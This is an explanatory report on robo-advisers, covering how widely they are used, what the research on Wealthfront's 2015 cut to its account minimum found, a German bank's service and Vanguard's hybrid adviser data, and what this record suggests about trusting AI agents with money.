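# When People Hand Real Money to Automated Agents: What Robo-Advisers Show and What It Implies for AI Agents

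## What a robo-adviser does and how many people use one

A robo-adviser is a service in which software chooses a client's investments and usually trades to maintain them. The services spread in the early 2010s on a promise to replace human financial advisers, but they have not done so. Morningstar (2025), an investment research firm, estimated that American services managed between $634 billion and $754 billion in 2024. That is about 2% of the $36.8 trillion held by US investors with $100,000 to $5 million each.

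Although the share is small, people have let programs run part of their savings for well over a decade, while firms, regulators and pollsters kept count. Few other cases of the public giving software authority over something important have left such a long record. That record became relevant to AI agents in 2026, when brokers began to connect them to customer accounts. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks, such as placing trades, on a user's behalf. Whether people will trust agents with money depends partly on why they trusted robo-advisers. There are four competing explanations: the services were cheap and easy to join, a human adviser backed up the program, firms presented the choice in a way that favoured delegation, or the law held somebody responsible.

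### One client's path

A robo-adviser begins by giving the client a questionnaire. Fidelity Go asks about the client's goal, time horizon, tolerance for risk, investment experience and household finances. Good questionnaires separate the client's willingness to see the account fall (risk tolerance) from the ability to absorb the loss (risk capacity). Wealthfront tests for both, while Betterment leans towards capacity, asking how much money the client will need and when. Morningstar faulted the broker E-Trade for leaving capacity out. Because of these differences, the same person could answer honestly at several firms and get different portfolios.

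The client's answers produce a risk score, which determines the portfolio they get from a fixed set. Merrill offers five risk levels, Fidelity Go eight, Schwab twelve and Wealthfront twenty. Most of the portfolios consist of index funds, which cost little to run because they buy a whole market instead of picking shares. If the score leads to 60% stocks and 40% bonds, the program divides a $10,000 deposit into $6,000 of stock funds and $4,000 of bond funds. The median annual fee in Morningstar's review is 0.25% of assets, or $25 on this account, compared with $100 for a traditional adviser charging 1%.

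From then on, the program mainly keeps the portfolio close to the mix the client agreed to. Vanguard's service rebalances when a portfolio drifts more than five percentage points from its target. If stocks rise 20% while bonds stay flat, the client has $7,200 in stocks out of $11,200, or 64.3%, and the program does nothing. If stocks rise 30%, the client has $7,800 in stocks out of $11,800, or 66.1%, and the program rebalances. Sixty per cent of $11,800 is $7,080, so it sells $720 of stock funds and buys $720 of bond funds. The trade restores the level of risk the client accepted and doesn't rely on a market forecast.

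In an ordinary taxable account, that sale produces a taxable gain of $166, because the client bought the $720 of stock funds for about $554. Many robo-advisers reduce such taxes through tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment that has fallen in order to record the loss. Suppose a fund the client bought for $2,000 drops to $1,800 later in the year. The program sells it, moves the $1,800 into a similar fund so that the mix barely changes, and sets the $200 loss against the $166 gain. It doesn't buy the same fund again because US tax law disallows the loss if the investor buys a "substantially identical" investment within 30 days. Part of the benefit is only a delay in tax, since the replacement has a lower purchase price on record and a recovery will bring a larger gain when the client finally sells. Betterment split its US stock holdings into large, medium and small companies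 to create more chances to harvest a loss, Wealthfront harvests losses on individual shares, and Fidelity Go does not offer the feature.

### How much the client hands over

The client in this example never approved the $720 sale. Programs differ in how much approval they need, and three levels cover the cases that matter. At the lowest level, the program recommends a portfolio or a trade, and the client carries it out or ignores it. At the next level, the program prepares the order and waits for the client to confirm it. At the highest level, the program acts under standing authority, which is permission to trade in a client's account without asking before each trade. Lawyers call this discretionary authority.

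Asking a chatbot what to do with a bonus is the lowest degree of delegation, and it has become common. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports on a Gallup poll from spring 2026, in which 18% of American adults who had looked for financial guidance in the past year had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Claude. A robo-adviser that rebalances has standing authority to trade, but only in a short list of funds and only to hold a mix that the client accepted at the start. At E-Trade the client can move that mix only one step up or down the risk scale. The degree of delegation therefore measures how often a program must ask for approval, and is a poor guide to how wide a choice it has. An AI agent that needs approval for every order but may propose any share on the market could expose its user to more bad judgement than a robo-adviser that never asks.

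A pure robo-adviser gives clients no human financial adviser, while in a hybrid service software manages the portfolio and human advisers talk to clients. Morningstar found only one pure service left in January 2025. Wealthfront, which offers planning tools but no human advisers, fits the description. Clients of a hybrid service may still have no access to a human adviser if their balance is too small. Betterment reserves its financial planners for clients with at least $100,000, Vanguard requires $50,000, and Fidelity Go offers coaching calls above $25,000. Whether the service is pure or hybrid, a firm registered as an investment adviser in the United States owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must act in their interest, with care and loyalty, and disclose conflicts of interest.

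### Who signs up

The most detailed data on who uses robo-advisers dates from 2020, when the research firm Hearts & Wallets surveyed 5,461 US households and found that 8% had money with one. Use rose steeply with wealth. According to Financial Planning's *Who actually uses robo advisors?*, half of millennials with at least $500,000 to invest used one, compared with 22% of those with $50,000 to $500,000 and 10% of those with less than $50,000. Age mattered at least as much. Among people with at least $500,000 to invest, 18% of Generation X and 5% of baby boomers used one.

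Nearly half of users called themselves experienced or very experienced investors, contrary to the common image of the robo-adviser's client as a beginner with little to lose. Of that experienced group, 57% also used a human professional. Most of the wealthier clients gave the program only a small part of their portfolio. It is easier to try a program with some of your money when you hold a large sum elsewhere, so these figures reflect willingness to experiment as well as trust.

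Two outlets reported this well-known survey's headline figure differently. InvestmentNews' *Robos gain traction with affluent millennials* (2020) reported that half of the millennials using robo-advisers had $500,000 or more. Financial Planning reported the figure as the share of wealthy millennials who use robo-advisers. That reading is more plausible because the shares for the three wealth brackets add up to 82%. If they divided up a single group of users, they would add up to about 100%.

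The newest breakdown by age comes from a 2025 Cogent Syndicated report, which surveyed 5,038 investors with at least $100,000. One in five used robo-advice, the highest level in three years. The share was 55% in Generation Z (up from 39% in 2023), 42% among millennials and 24% in Generation X, according to Money Management's *Robo-advice gaining traction among young investors*. The overall 20% is not comparable with the 8% that Hearts & Wallets reported five years earlier, which was a share of all households. People in their twenties with $100,000 to invest are also not typical of Generation Z.

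The share of people who use robo-advisers depends heavily on which group is surveyed, as a rough calculation shows. *Investors in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025) reported that 34% of American adults held investments outside retirement accounts in 2024. Of the 2,861 such investors who took the survey, 44% had at least $100,000 in those investments, or about 15% of all adults. If one in five of that wealthier group used robo-advisers, they would make up 3% of all adults. The true figure would be higher, because poorer people also use robo-advisers and many people invest through retirement accounts, but 3% is about the level found in other surveys of the general public.

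Those surveys give low numbers. In 2022 the personal finance site MagnifyMoney polled nearly 1,600 US adults and found that 63% were open to using a robo-adviser and 1% used one, as ABA Banking Journal reported in *Poll* (2022). Financial Health Network's *What's Holding Back Consumers From Using AI Financial Tools* found that 3% of US households turned to a robo-adviser app for financial information in the year to spring 2024, the same share that turned to a general chatbot. An early Wells Fargo survey with Gallup found 5% among investors. In the spring 2026 Gallup poll of 5,075 adults aged 21 and over, people seeking guidance named robo-advisers less often than they named friends or influencers, as Morga (2026) noted in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*.

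The best-designed measurement comes from Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, interviewed 17,950 adults from a random sample of addresses in 2024. The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) found that 1.5% of adults, roughly 800,000 people, had received automated advice on investments or pensions in the previous 12 months. The share had risen from 0.7% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2022, but it did not grow between 2022 and 2024, even though the proportion of adults who had heard of any provider rose from 22% to 25%. Human advisers at financial advice firms reached 6.4% of adults, about four times as many.

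### Why the counts disagree

Some of the spread, from 1% to 20%, comes from how the surveys worded their questions. Hearts & Wallets counted households with money in an automated portfolio. The Financial Health Network asked where people looked for information, so a client who never consults the app could truthfully leave it out. The FCA asked about advice received in the past year. Someone who opened an account in 2019 and has let it run ever since might well answer no, despite having delegated more completely than anyone who spent the year reading recommendations. Clients who give a robo-adviser standing authority have little to do and therefore little to remember, so surveys of recent activity probably miss some of the most settled users.

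People are also often unsure about their own accounts. In the Hearts & Wallets survey, 10% of investors who called themselves "very inexperienced" did not know whether they had money with a robo-adviser, more than the 8% of all households that said they did. The confusion extends beyond automated services. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of investors were unsure whether their account allowed options trading, 18% did not know how much they paid in fees, and another 20% thought they paid nothing. Such answers don't show whether a survey count is too high or too low, because clients who forget they use a robo-adviser lower it and people who mistake an ordinary trading app for one raise it.

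Company figures don't depend on people's memory, but they have other problems. One is that a client can have more than one account. At the end of April 2026 Wealthfront had about 1.46 million clients with money on its platform and about 1.9 million accounts, so counting accounts as clients would overstate the number of clients by about 30%. Rankings also depend on definitions. Betterment advertises itself as the largest independent digital financial adviser, and its *How the "largest independent digital financial advisor" is determined* (2026) explains that "independent" covers only firms that do not create the funds they distribute. Wealthfront has a Treasury money market fund under its own name, so it would seem to be excluded whatever its size.

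Total assets under management, the value of the money a firm invests for its clients, are more misleading. Hybrid services run by large, established firms dominate the industry. Of the five services that Morningstar rated above average or better, only Wealthfront had no human advisers. Its investment business held $40.8 billion in June 2025, between 5% and 7% of Morningstar's estimate for the whole American industry in 2024. If Wealthfront is the last service without human advisers, firms that also employ people to talk to clients manage well over nine-tenths of the money the industry counts as robo-advice. Those firms' totals do not show how many of their clients ever talk to an adviser.

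Much of the money on these platforms is not invested by software. Canada's Wealthsimple had $169.2 billion and 3.8 million clients at the end of September 2026, but Wealthsimple (2026) combines investing, chequing and business products in those numbers. Wealthfront is a more useful case because it publishes a breakdown. As of July 2025, its platform held $88.2 billion for more than 1.3 million clients, about $67,000 each. According to Renaissance Capital's *Digital financial advisory platform Wealthfront files for an estimated $250 million IPO* (2025), 53% of the money was in cash management. In a cash account, which pays interest on savings, the client decides how much to put in and when to take it out, and the program makes hardly any decisions about risk. The other 47%, about $41 billion, was in the part of the business where software chooses investments. Some of those clients may still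 make their own choices, since Wealthfront also lets people buy individual stocks.

Cash has since fallen to 45% of the money on Wealthfront's platform. For June 2026, Wealthfront (2026) reported a total of $99.1 billion, with $54.3 billion in investment advisory accounts and $44.8 billion in cash. Some of the change came from clients moving savings into investments, as net transfers from cash to investment accounts set a record for the second consecutive quarter in the three months to January 2026 (Wealthfront, 2026). Rising markets probably contributed more. Advisory assets grew by $13.6 billion, or 33%, in the year to June, while the number of clients grew by 15%. Net deposits into advisory accounts were $399 million in June, and twelve months at that pace would account for less than $5 billion of the increase.

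By September 2026, Wealthfront held about $101 billion. It had 13% more clients than a year earlier, a slightly slower rate of growth than in June (Lambe, 2026, *Wealthfront Adds $532 Million in September Net Deposits*).

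## The view that low cost and easy entry bring people in

In the first half of 2015, Wealthfront, which now has about 1.5 million clients, required at least $5,000 to join. A private wealth manager typically wanted at least $100,000, as Reher and Sokolinski noted in *Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management* (2022). An adviser who charges 1% earns $50 a year from a $5,000 account, which pays for very little of the adviser's time, whereas a program can manage one more small account at almost no extra cost.

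On this view, people were already willing to delegate, but fees and minimums kept them out. The economist Marion Laboure argued in a column that cheap automated services could "democratise finance" by opening investment to younger workers and the larger middle class. This explanation is simple because it doesn't require any change in how people feel about software. It can also be tested. If a firm lowers its minimum and changes nothing else, people who could not afford the old minimum should join in large numbers, while richer people should behave much as before.

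### Wealthfront's cut from $5,000 to $500

On July 7, 2015, Wealthfront lowered its minimum to $500, saying that young investors had asked for the change. In the announcement, it also attacked rivals for their monthly fees. Its chief executive, Adam Nash, singled out Betterment, which charged $3 a month on accounts under $10,000 unless the client set up automatic deposits of $100 a month. The fee came to $36 a year, or 7.2% of a $500 account and 36% of a $100 account. Betterment's chief executive, Jon Stein, called the attack a marketing ploy and knowingly inaccurate, according to Financial Planning's *Wealthfront Slashes Minimums, But Growth Not Guaranteed*. Even a firm with no minimum can put off small savers with a flat fee. Wealthfront charged nothing on the first $10,000 and 0.25% above that both before and after the cut, so what happened next is evidence about minimums, not fees.

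Wealthfront cut its account minimum without warning and launched no other product at the time, which made the cut a natural experiment. For *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, Reher and Sokolinski (2024) obtained the firm's records of weekly deposits from December 2014 to February 2016. The records covered 9,702 investors, 4,366 who joined before the cut and 5,336 who joined after it. Each had reported their age, income and liquid assets, meaning cash, savings, funds, shares and retirement accounts. The old minimum of $5,000 equalled about 30% of the median American household's liquid assets, and 37% of households had less than $5,000 in such assets.

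The two economists grouped the investors by their place in the national distribution of wealth. The poorest fifth of Americans had less than $1,000, and the next two fifths had between $1,000 and $42,000. The economists call this second group the middle class, although they conceded in the 2022 draft that most Americans would say "lower-middle class". Investors with more than $42,000 formed the comparison group.

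The comparison uses a method called difference-in-differences. Reher and Sokolinski measured how sign-ups changed among middle-class investors after the July 2015 cut and subtracted the change among richer investors, whom the old minimum had seldom constrained. The subtraction is needed because Wealthfront was already growing quickly, and press coverage or a rising stock market could have drawn in both groups. The difference is the effect of the cut, provided sign-ups in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. They did so in the months before July 2015 and diverged in the month of the cut.

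The middle class made up about 15% of the clients who joined before the cut and about 30% of those who joined after it. With age, income, home state and attitude to risk held constant, middle-class investors were 14 percentage points more likely than richer ones to have joined after the cut rather than before it. From this gap the economists calculated that the cut raised the number of middle-class clients in the sample by 108%. A draft from three years earlier, *Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2021), put the figure at 110%.

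The most persuasive detail is the size of people's first deposits. Before the minimum deposit was cut, 55% of middle-class clients opened their account with $5,000 or slightly more, as one would expect of people who wanted to put in less but could not. Afterwards, only 9% opened with that amount, two-thirds put in less than $5,000, and the median first deposit fell to $2,000. Most of the new middle-class clients do not seem to have been just trying the service out, since 72% deposited more money later.

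Reher and Sokolinski also checked other explanations. Wealthfront's advertising spending peaked at $3 million a month just before the cut, but the company spent more in wealthy areas than in middle-class ones, and the middle-class response was no stronger where it spent more. The new clients also did not seem to come from competitors, since client numbers at the robo-advisers Betterment and Personal Capital kept growing at about the same pace.

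### Who did not come, and how much the firm grew

The poorest fifth did not respond. A person with less than $1,000 would have had to hand over at least half of it to meet even the new minimum. *Democratizing Financial Advice* (2019), an early draft by Reher and Sokolinski, seems to contradict this. It reported that households with under $10,000 moved 59% of their portfolio to the robo-adviser in response to the cut. Most of the conflict comes from how the two versions group people by wealth. Households with under $10,000 were the poorest tenth of Wealthfront's clients, not of the country. They included people with $1,000 to $6,000, whom the published paper places in the middle class and who responded most strongly. The 59% is also a projection, calculated by multiplying a weekly effect by 52.

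Cutting the minimum changed who joined much more than how many joined. By the published estimate, the cut raised the total number of clients by only 13%. The number of clients in the sample grew by 122% over the same months, so the cut accounts for about a tenth of the growth. It accounts for less than half of the growth even among middle-class clients, whose number in the sample rose by roughly 240%. Many people of modest means were joining while the service still looked expensive to enter, or would have joined without the cut.

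Defenders of the view can reply that the method understates the total because it counts only the extra response of the middle class and misses any richer people the cut attracted. Reher and Sun (2019), in *Automated Financial Management*, found some sign of this in Wealthfront's 2015 data, where new accounts jumped among both richer and poorer clients in the week of the cut. The cut may have drawn in people who could already afford $5,000, or publicity may have caused the jump.

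Reher and Sun (Sun worked at Wealthfront) divided clients at the median wealth of $107,500. After the cut, weekly new accounts rose about 75% more in the poorer half than in the richer half, and deposits into new accounts rose about 27% more (log differences of 0.56 and 0.24). Deposits rose less than accounts because the new accounts were small. Many people in the poorer half would not usually be considered poor.

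The same paper contains the most direct evidence on fees, and it does not support the view. In 2016 Wealthfront offered a free online tool that reviewed accounts people held elsewhere. Among 2,638 such accounts, people paying higher fees were no more likely to become clients, but people with badly diversified portfolios were somewhat more likely to. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of risk from particular holdings, rather than from the market as a whole, raised the chance of joining by about 3 percentage points. The median account in this group held more than $400,000, so the result doesn't rule out that fees deter small savers. It does suggest that lower fees did not attract the people who would have saved the most from them.

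### What the new clients gained

If people were kept out of something they wanted, letting them in should have made them better off. Reher and Sokolinski estimated the gain with a model of how a person earns, saves and invests from age 25 until death. In the model, an investor either runs a portfolio alone or uses the robo-adviser, which invests better but requires a minimum investment. They based the two portfolios on data from 1,913 investors who had used Wealthfront's review tool, comparing the holdings each person had chosen with those the program would have chosen. Middle-class investors' own portfolios had an expected return of 8.0% a year and a volatility (how widely returns swing) of 21%, compared with 10.2% and 14% for the program's portfolios.

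The economists calculated that the new minimum benefited the new middle-class clients as much as consuming 0.77% more every year under the old one would have, or $385 a year for someone who spends $50,000. The gain was 0.58% for people aged 25 to 35 and 1.68% for those aged 56 to 65. Younger people gain less because most of them would have saved enough to meet the old minimum before long. A 55-year-old with $6,000 would have stayed out for about half of their remaining working years.

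These figures are much less settled than the sign-up figures. In the 2022 draft, the estimated average gain was 2%, and people over 55 gained only about a fifth more than those under 36. In the published version, the average gain is less than half as large, and people over 55 gain nearly three times as much as those under 36. In his *Discussion of "Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management"* (2022), the finance economist Jonathan Reuter questioned how a median deposit of $2,000, from people with a median of $18,000, could raise lifetime welfare by 2%. The lower published estimate answers part of his objection. The rest depends on the model's assumptions, including one that nobody holds both a self-managed portfolio and a robo-adviser account.

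Reuter also pointed out that these households could have improved their portfolios without a robo-adviser by buying a target-date fund, a single fund that shifts from stocks to bonds as its owner nears retirement. He asked why people would know that a robo-adviser beats their own choices but not know the same of a target-date fund. In the published paper's comparison, someone who already held a Vanguard target-date fund would gain 0.23% from the robo-adviser, less than a third of the average gain. Reher and Sokolinski reply that some gain remains because the robo-adviser adjusts to a client's wealth as well as age. But by their figure, most of the benefit was already available from a fund with a $1,000 minimum, so the robo-adviser's $5,000 minimum cannot be the whole reason these households had not found help.

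### Customers of a German bank

Wealthfront's deposit records cover only people who joined, while a bank also has records of what its clients did beforehand and what other clients did instead. *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies the online subsidiary of a large German retail bank, which launched a robo-adviser in spring 2014. The service asks how much the client will invest, for how long and at what risk. Its model portfolios start at €100 a month or a lump sum of €3,000. Clients choose index funds, actively managed funds or a mix, and can change the program's suggestions before approving the purchase, so they delegate less than under Wealthfront's standing authority.

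By October 2017, 11,145 people had joined, and 60% of them were new to the bank. In the two years before the launch, the future users were 49 years old on average, about the same age as clients who managed their own investments and eight years younger than those with a human adviser. They lived on streets of similar wealth to the self-directed clients, so they were not obviously the young or the poor. They stood out for their caution, or perhaps neglect, keeping 29% of their portfolios in risky assets, against 41% for self-directed clients and 53% for those with a human adviser.

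Loos and colleagues followed 4,488 existing clients before and after they joined a robo-adviser. The share of their money in risky assets rose by 9.5 percentage points from an average of 45%. The share in index funds rose by 21 points from 12%, and their portfolios became less concentrated and less tilted towards German companies. Most of these effects were considerably larger for people who had managed their own money than for those who had worked with a human adviser. The share in index funds, for instance, rose by 21 points in the first group and about 5 in the second. If people who lack advice have the most to gain, that supports the case for unmet demand.

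Someone who has just decided to take more investment risk may join a robo-adviser for that reason, and would have changed their portfolio anyway. The bank's marketing campaigns help test whether this explains the results, because the bank contacted clients by email, letter or phone at randomly assigned times. Clients who joined after a message were probably responding to it rather than acting on a private change of mind. If private changes of mind explained the results, clients who joined unprompted should have changed their portfolios more. But their share of risky assets rose by 7.9 points, compared with 11.4 points for clients who joined after a campaign. Clients who joined within 30 days of a message changed their portfolios about as much as those who took longer.

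That is good evidence that the robo-adviser itself changed how clients invested, but weaker evidence about why they came, because everyone in the comparison had agreed to use it. The authors claim only limited evidence against self-selection, and their method may not fully remove the effects of the period's strong markets and low interest rates.

The bank also contacted more than 106,000 existing clients in 2014 and 2015. By late 2017, 11,145 people had joined, most of them new to the bank, so more than nine in ten of the clients contacted had stayed out. They did so even though they already had an account, had heard of the service, and could start with €100 a month.

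### Why so many small savers still stay out

Reuter's main criticism of the Wealthfront study is also about the difference between people who join and everyone else. The deposit records cover only people who had heard of robo-advisers, trusted one and expected to benefit. They can show how lowering a barrier affected these willing people, but not how many people are willing. Reuter suggested that some middle-class households may distrust algorithms or overrate their own portfolios, and that neither group would respond to a lower minimum.

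Reher and Sokolinski accept part of this. They describe their estimate of the effect on sign-ups as an upper bound for the general population, and their estimate of the welfare gain as a lower bound, because less experienced investors would move to the same portfolio from worse ones. The cut also raised the chance that a middle-class investor would join by 10.6 points among people who used the review tool, many of whom rejected the program's proposal after seeing it. But using the tool meant entering a brokerage password on the robo-adviser's website, and people who do that are already more curious and more trusting than most.

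Their model gives a rough idea of how much the minimum leaves unexplained. It assumes that everyone knows about the robo-adviser and would prefer it if there were no minimum. Under these assumptions, 43% of the clients who joined after the cut should have been middle class, but the actual share was 28%. The economists consider the model's overall fit good, and a model this simple could be off for several reasons. Still, the shortfall is what one would expect if some people stayed away because they didn't know about the robo-adviser or didn't trust it.

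Evidence since 2015 fits this view less well. Low minimums have been available for a long time, yet robo-advisers remain more common among wealthy people than among small savers. In the MagnifyMoney poll, most American adults were open to using one, but hardly any did. Sharma's *Robo Advisors*, in a list of five large services from about the same time, gives minimums of zero for Betterment, $500 for Wealthfront and $50,000 for Vanguard. Yet Vanguard managed $207 billion, more than twice as much as the other two combined.

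Defenders of this view can fairly answer that the Vanguard comparison measures money, not people. One client at Vanguard's minimum brings in as much money as a hundred at Wealthfront's, so assets under management are a poor measure of how many people a low minimum lets in. Defenders can add that entry cost more than it appeared to. Betterment charged $4 a month on accounts under $20,000 unless the client made regular deposits of at least $250 a month, and that fee is 9.6% a year on a $500 balance. Most middle-class households also had no access to robo-advice inside their employers' retirement plans, as Reuter observed, and many of them keep their investments there.

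None of this explains the majority in the poll who were open to a robo-adviser but did not have one. The view can account for them only if cost includes the time it takes to find a service, understand it and decide. That is reasonable, since these are real costs, but it changes the claim. Firms can cut an account minimum in a day, but they can't reduce the effort of choosing that quickly, and some of that effort goes into deciding whether to trust the program.

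An industry analyst made a similar point in the week of the cut. Bob Hedges of the consulting firm A.T. Kearney told Financial Planning that the cut was "not an important competitive development", because low costs and "how frictionless investing becomes" would decide which firms succeeded. The later estimate of 13% supports him on the firm's growth. The defenders reply that he was judging a business strategy, not whether people of modest means could get in. Rob Foregger, co-founder of the digital advice platform Next Capital, saw the cut as a long-term bet in which Wealthfront would lose money on small accounts in the hope that their owners grew richer.

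Data from the German bank could better test what brings people in besides low fees and minimums. The bank randomly excluded about 7,000 clients from its campaigns, and they faced the same fees and minimums as the clients it contacted. Comparing sign-ups in the two groups would show how many people join because the bank told them about the service. Loos and colleagues' 2024 paper sets out a plan for using these groups but does not yet report results.

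## The view that people need a human adviser beside the program

Most of the clients whom the German bank told about its robo-adviser stayed out, although joining was cheap. Perhaps they did not want to leave their savings to software with nobody to talk to. The think tank Brookings says in *Robo advice an effective tool to reduce inequalities* that firms offer hybrid services, which add human contact, to attract people who do not trust algorithms enough to rely on them alone. If the adviser's role is to make people willing to let the program invest their money, contact with an adviser should bring in people who would otherwise hesitate. Good advisers should also keep clients longer, even when they have no influence on returns.

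The best evidence comes from Vanguard, the American fund company. In February 2019 its hybrid service, Personal Advisor Services, managed $115 billion, more than all other robo-advisers combined. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, used its records to study who joined, who left and how often clients logged in. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, compared clients with different advisers. Their paper does not name the company, but an earlier draft does. Vanguard sells human advice, so it has a stake in the answer. Utkus worked there until 2020, and Greig was on its staff when the second paper appeared.

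### Who signed up

After the usual questionnaire, the program drafts a financial plan and picks one of five "glide paths", schedules for changing the mix of stocks and bonds over time. A human adviser then explains the plan. If the client accepts it, the program gets standing authority, moves the money into the new portfolio and reviews it every quarter. Clients can ask their adviser to change the holdings, but Rossi and Utkus heard that this seldom happens. The service costs 0.30% a year on balances under $5 million.

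Rossi and Utkus had complete records for 319,147 people who had managed their own money at Vanguard and showed interest in the service. Of these, 31% joined, as did 39% of those who began enrolling. Everyone who finished enrolling let the program carry out its plan, so people who had doubts backed out before then. Most interested people turned the service down even though it came with a human adviser.

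The two economists ran a regression on 202,571 people who had begun to enrol. It estimates how much each characteristic changes the chance of joining when the others stay the same. For characteristics that vary by degree, the table shows the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely people differ.

| In the month enrolment began | Change in the chance of joining |
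|---|---|
| Adviser scheduled a meeting | +8.0 percentage points |
| Client scheduled a meeting | +0.4 (too small to distinguish from zero) |
| Higher fees on the client's existing funds | +3.5 |
| Greater wealth | −3.7 |
| More volatile stock market | +2.2 |
| More volatile personal portfolio | +1.8 |

The meeting has the largest effect of the six, at eight points, or about a fifth of the 39% who joined. But everyone had to talk to an adviser before joining, so a meeting in the first month may only mark an enrolment that was already moving quickly. Advisers may also have called the most promising prospects first. Client keenness is a less convincing explanation, because people who booked their own meeting were no more likely to join. All the characteristics together explain about 4% of the variation in who joined. Rossi and Utkus (2020) wrote in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* that advisers'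 involvement raised the chance of joining "dramatically", but in the later published paper they concluded only that it "may play a role".

The result for wealth fits poorly with this view. Clients with more than $500,000 in the service get their own adviser, so if human contact were the main attraction, richer people should have been more interested in joining, but they were less interested. Some of them may have had an adviser elsewhere or felt confident on their own.

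The result for fees seems to support the low-cost explanation and differs from the result at Wealthfront, where people paying high fees were no more likely to join. Yet joining Vanguard's service usually raised a client's total costs. The average annual cost of clients' funds fell from 0.23% to 0.10%, but the advice fee brought the total to about 0.40%. On $400,000, close to the median account, that is $1,600 a year instead of $920. People who accepted the higher cost were paying for something besides cheap funds, perhaps the adviser, the better portfolio or the time they saved.

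### Who stayed

Researchers who study client departures often draw a survival curve, which shows the share of clients still enrolled at each point after joining. Suppose 100 clients join and 4 leave in the first year, so the curve is at 96% after one year. Of the 96 who remain, 46 joined too recently to have a second year on record, and 2 of the other 50 leave during theirs. Since 96% of those 50 stayed, the curve after two years is at 96% of 96%, or about 92%. Recent clients count only for as long as researchers can observe them, so the calculation doesn't depend on guessing whether they later left.

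Rossi and Utkus tracked client retention separately for Vanguard's three levels of service, which depend on how much money a client has in the service. Level 1 clients, with up to $500,000, have no adviser of their own, and the vast majority spoke to one only in the month they signed up. Level 2 clients, with $500,000 to $1 million, have a dedicated adviser and meetings every six months. Level 3 clients, with $1 million to $5 million, have a more experienced adviser who looks after fewer people. After four years, 76% of Level 1 clients, 83% of Level 2 clients and almost 90% of Level 3 clients remained. On average, about 7%, 5% and 3% left each year, respectively.

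The ranking fits the view, but it also matches the order of clients' wealth exactly. Richer clients may be more patient, or may have less need to withdraw savings for a large expense. Rossi and Utkus tried to separate the effects of wealth and service with a hazard model, which estimates the rate at which clients who are still enrolled leave at a given moment. A hazard ratio divides one group's rate by another's. Compared with Level 3 clients, Level 1 clients had a hazard ratio of 2.0, meaning they left at twice the rate, and Level 2 clients had a ratio of 1.4.

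Wealth made no difference to departures when the model left out service levels. Among clients at the same service level, however, an increase of one standard deviation in wealth raised the rate of leaving by 20%, which suggests that wealth alone does not explain why Level 3 clients stay.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Vanguard sets the level of service by the amount invested, which is also the model's measure of wealth. The model can separate the effects of service and wealth only by assuming that the rate of leaving changes smoothly with wealth, so that any jump at $500,000 or $1 million must come from the service. Comparing clients just under $500,000 with clients just over it would require a much weaker assumption, since the two groups have almost the same wealth.

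Clients who scheduled a meeting themselves in the month they enrolled later left at a rate about 17% lower, but a meeting the adviser scheduled did not lower the rate. This is the opposite of the pattern for joining. An adviser's call may help persuade people to join without making them more loyal, while clients who make contact themselves may be more committed from the start. Familiarity with the company also helped, as departures after four years were five percentage points lower among people who had been with Vanguard longer.

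### How closely clients watched the program

People who managed their own money at Vanguard logged in on 4.3 days a month. In the month the program took over, new clients logged in on about five more days than before. The increase shrank to two days in the next month and to one day by the sixth. By the thirty-fifth month, the last in the data, they logged in on 1.5 fewer days a month than before they joined.

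Time spent on the site fell sooner. Clients spent an extra 90 minutes there in the first month, returned to their earlier level within two months, and eventually spent about 30 minutes less a month than before, or six hours a year. People report much larger savings in *The emotional and time value of advice*, a Vanguard survey by Costa, Martino and de la Fuente, which puts the time that advice saves clients at over 100 hours a year. The survey asked about time saved at work, including time spent away from Vanguard's website, so the two figures measure different things, and only the smaller one comes from observed behaviour.

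Rossi and Utkus think clients spend the first months working out what the program does and then come to trust it. Logins from computers fell, while use of the phone app, which mainly shows the balance, stayed higher than before. Logins may also have fallen because clients who no longer place trades have less need to log in, or because clients who checked closely and disliked what they found left before the thirty-fifth month.

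Clients watch most closely in the first weeks, when the program has done little except set up the portfolio. Later they mostly glance at the total, which is enough to notice a large loss but not to tell whether the program is still following the plan they accepted.

### Clients whose adviser depended on the calendar

Rossi and Utkus call their results "descriptive rather than causal" because people chose whether to join and how much to invest. Greig and colleagues found a part of the service that came closer to an experiment, which was how clients were assigned to advisers. Between 2014 and 2018, a new client got whichever adviser was free at the first call, and the company tried to spread the work evenly, so neither side chose the other for skill or personality.

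The researchers rated each adviser by the share of clients who stayed. For each client, they calculated the rating from the adviser's other clients only, so that the client's own departure could not lower the rating used to predict it. If advisers made no difference, knowing whether an adviser's other clients stayed would not help predict whether this one did. The researchers then split the advisers at the median into high-retention and low-retention groups.

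The two groups of clients were very similar before they joined. Those with high-retention advisers averaged 64.5 years old and the others 65.7. They had similar wealth ($947,000 and $994,000, a gap that could easily be due to chance), portfolios and past returns. The small differences in age, sex and years with Vanguard did not explain the results.

After one year, 96.2% of clients with high-retention advisers were still enrolled, compared with 95.5% of other clients. After three years, the figures were 90.6% and 86.8%. Clients with high-retention advisers left at a 25% lower rate (hazard ratio 0.75), and this difference barely changed when the researchers controlled for clients' characteristics and the week in which events took place.

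The gap was wider among clients who had lost money. The table shows the share of clients who left each month.

| | High-retention advisers | Low-retention advisers |
|---|---|---|
| All months | 0.35% | 0.47% |
| Average return since joining was positive | 0.33% | 0.44% |
| Average return since joining was negative | 0.43% | 0.62% |

Among clients whose average return was negative, about 620 in every 100,000 would leave low-retention advisers each month, compared with 430 for high-retention advisers. The evidence that this gap widens after losses is fairly weak when based on average returns, but stronger when based only on the previous month's return. Clients of high-retention advisers left at about 0.35% a month after either a gain or a loss, while the rate among other clients rose from 0.45% after a gain to 0.58% after a loss. Negative returns were uncommon in these years, so the study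 provides little evidence about a long or deep fall in the market.

High-retention advisers did not keep clients by choosing better investments. Adding the adviser's identity to a statistical model of clients' returns made almost no difference. The program gave advisers little choice of investments anyway, since about 82% of clients had portfolios that followed one pattern and another 13.5% followed a second.

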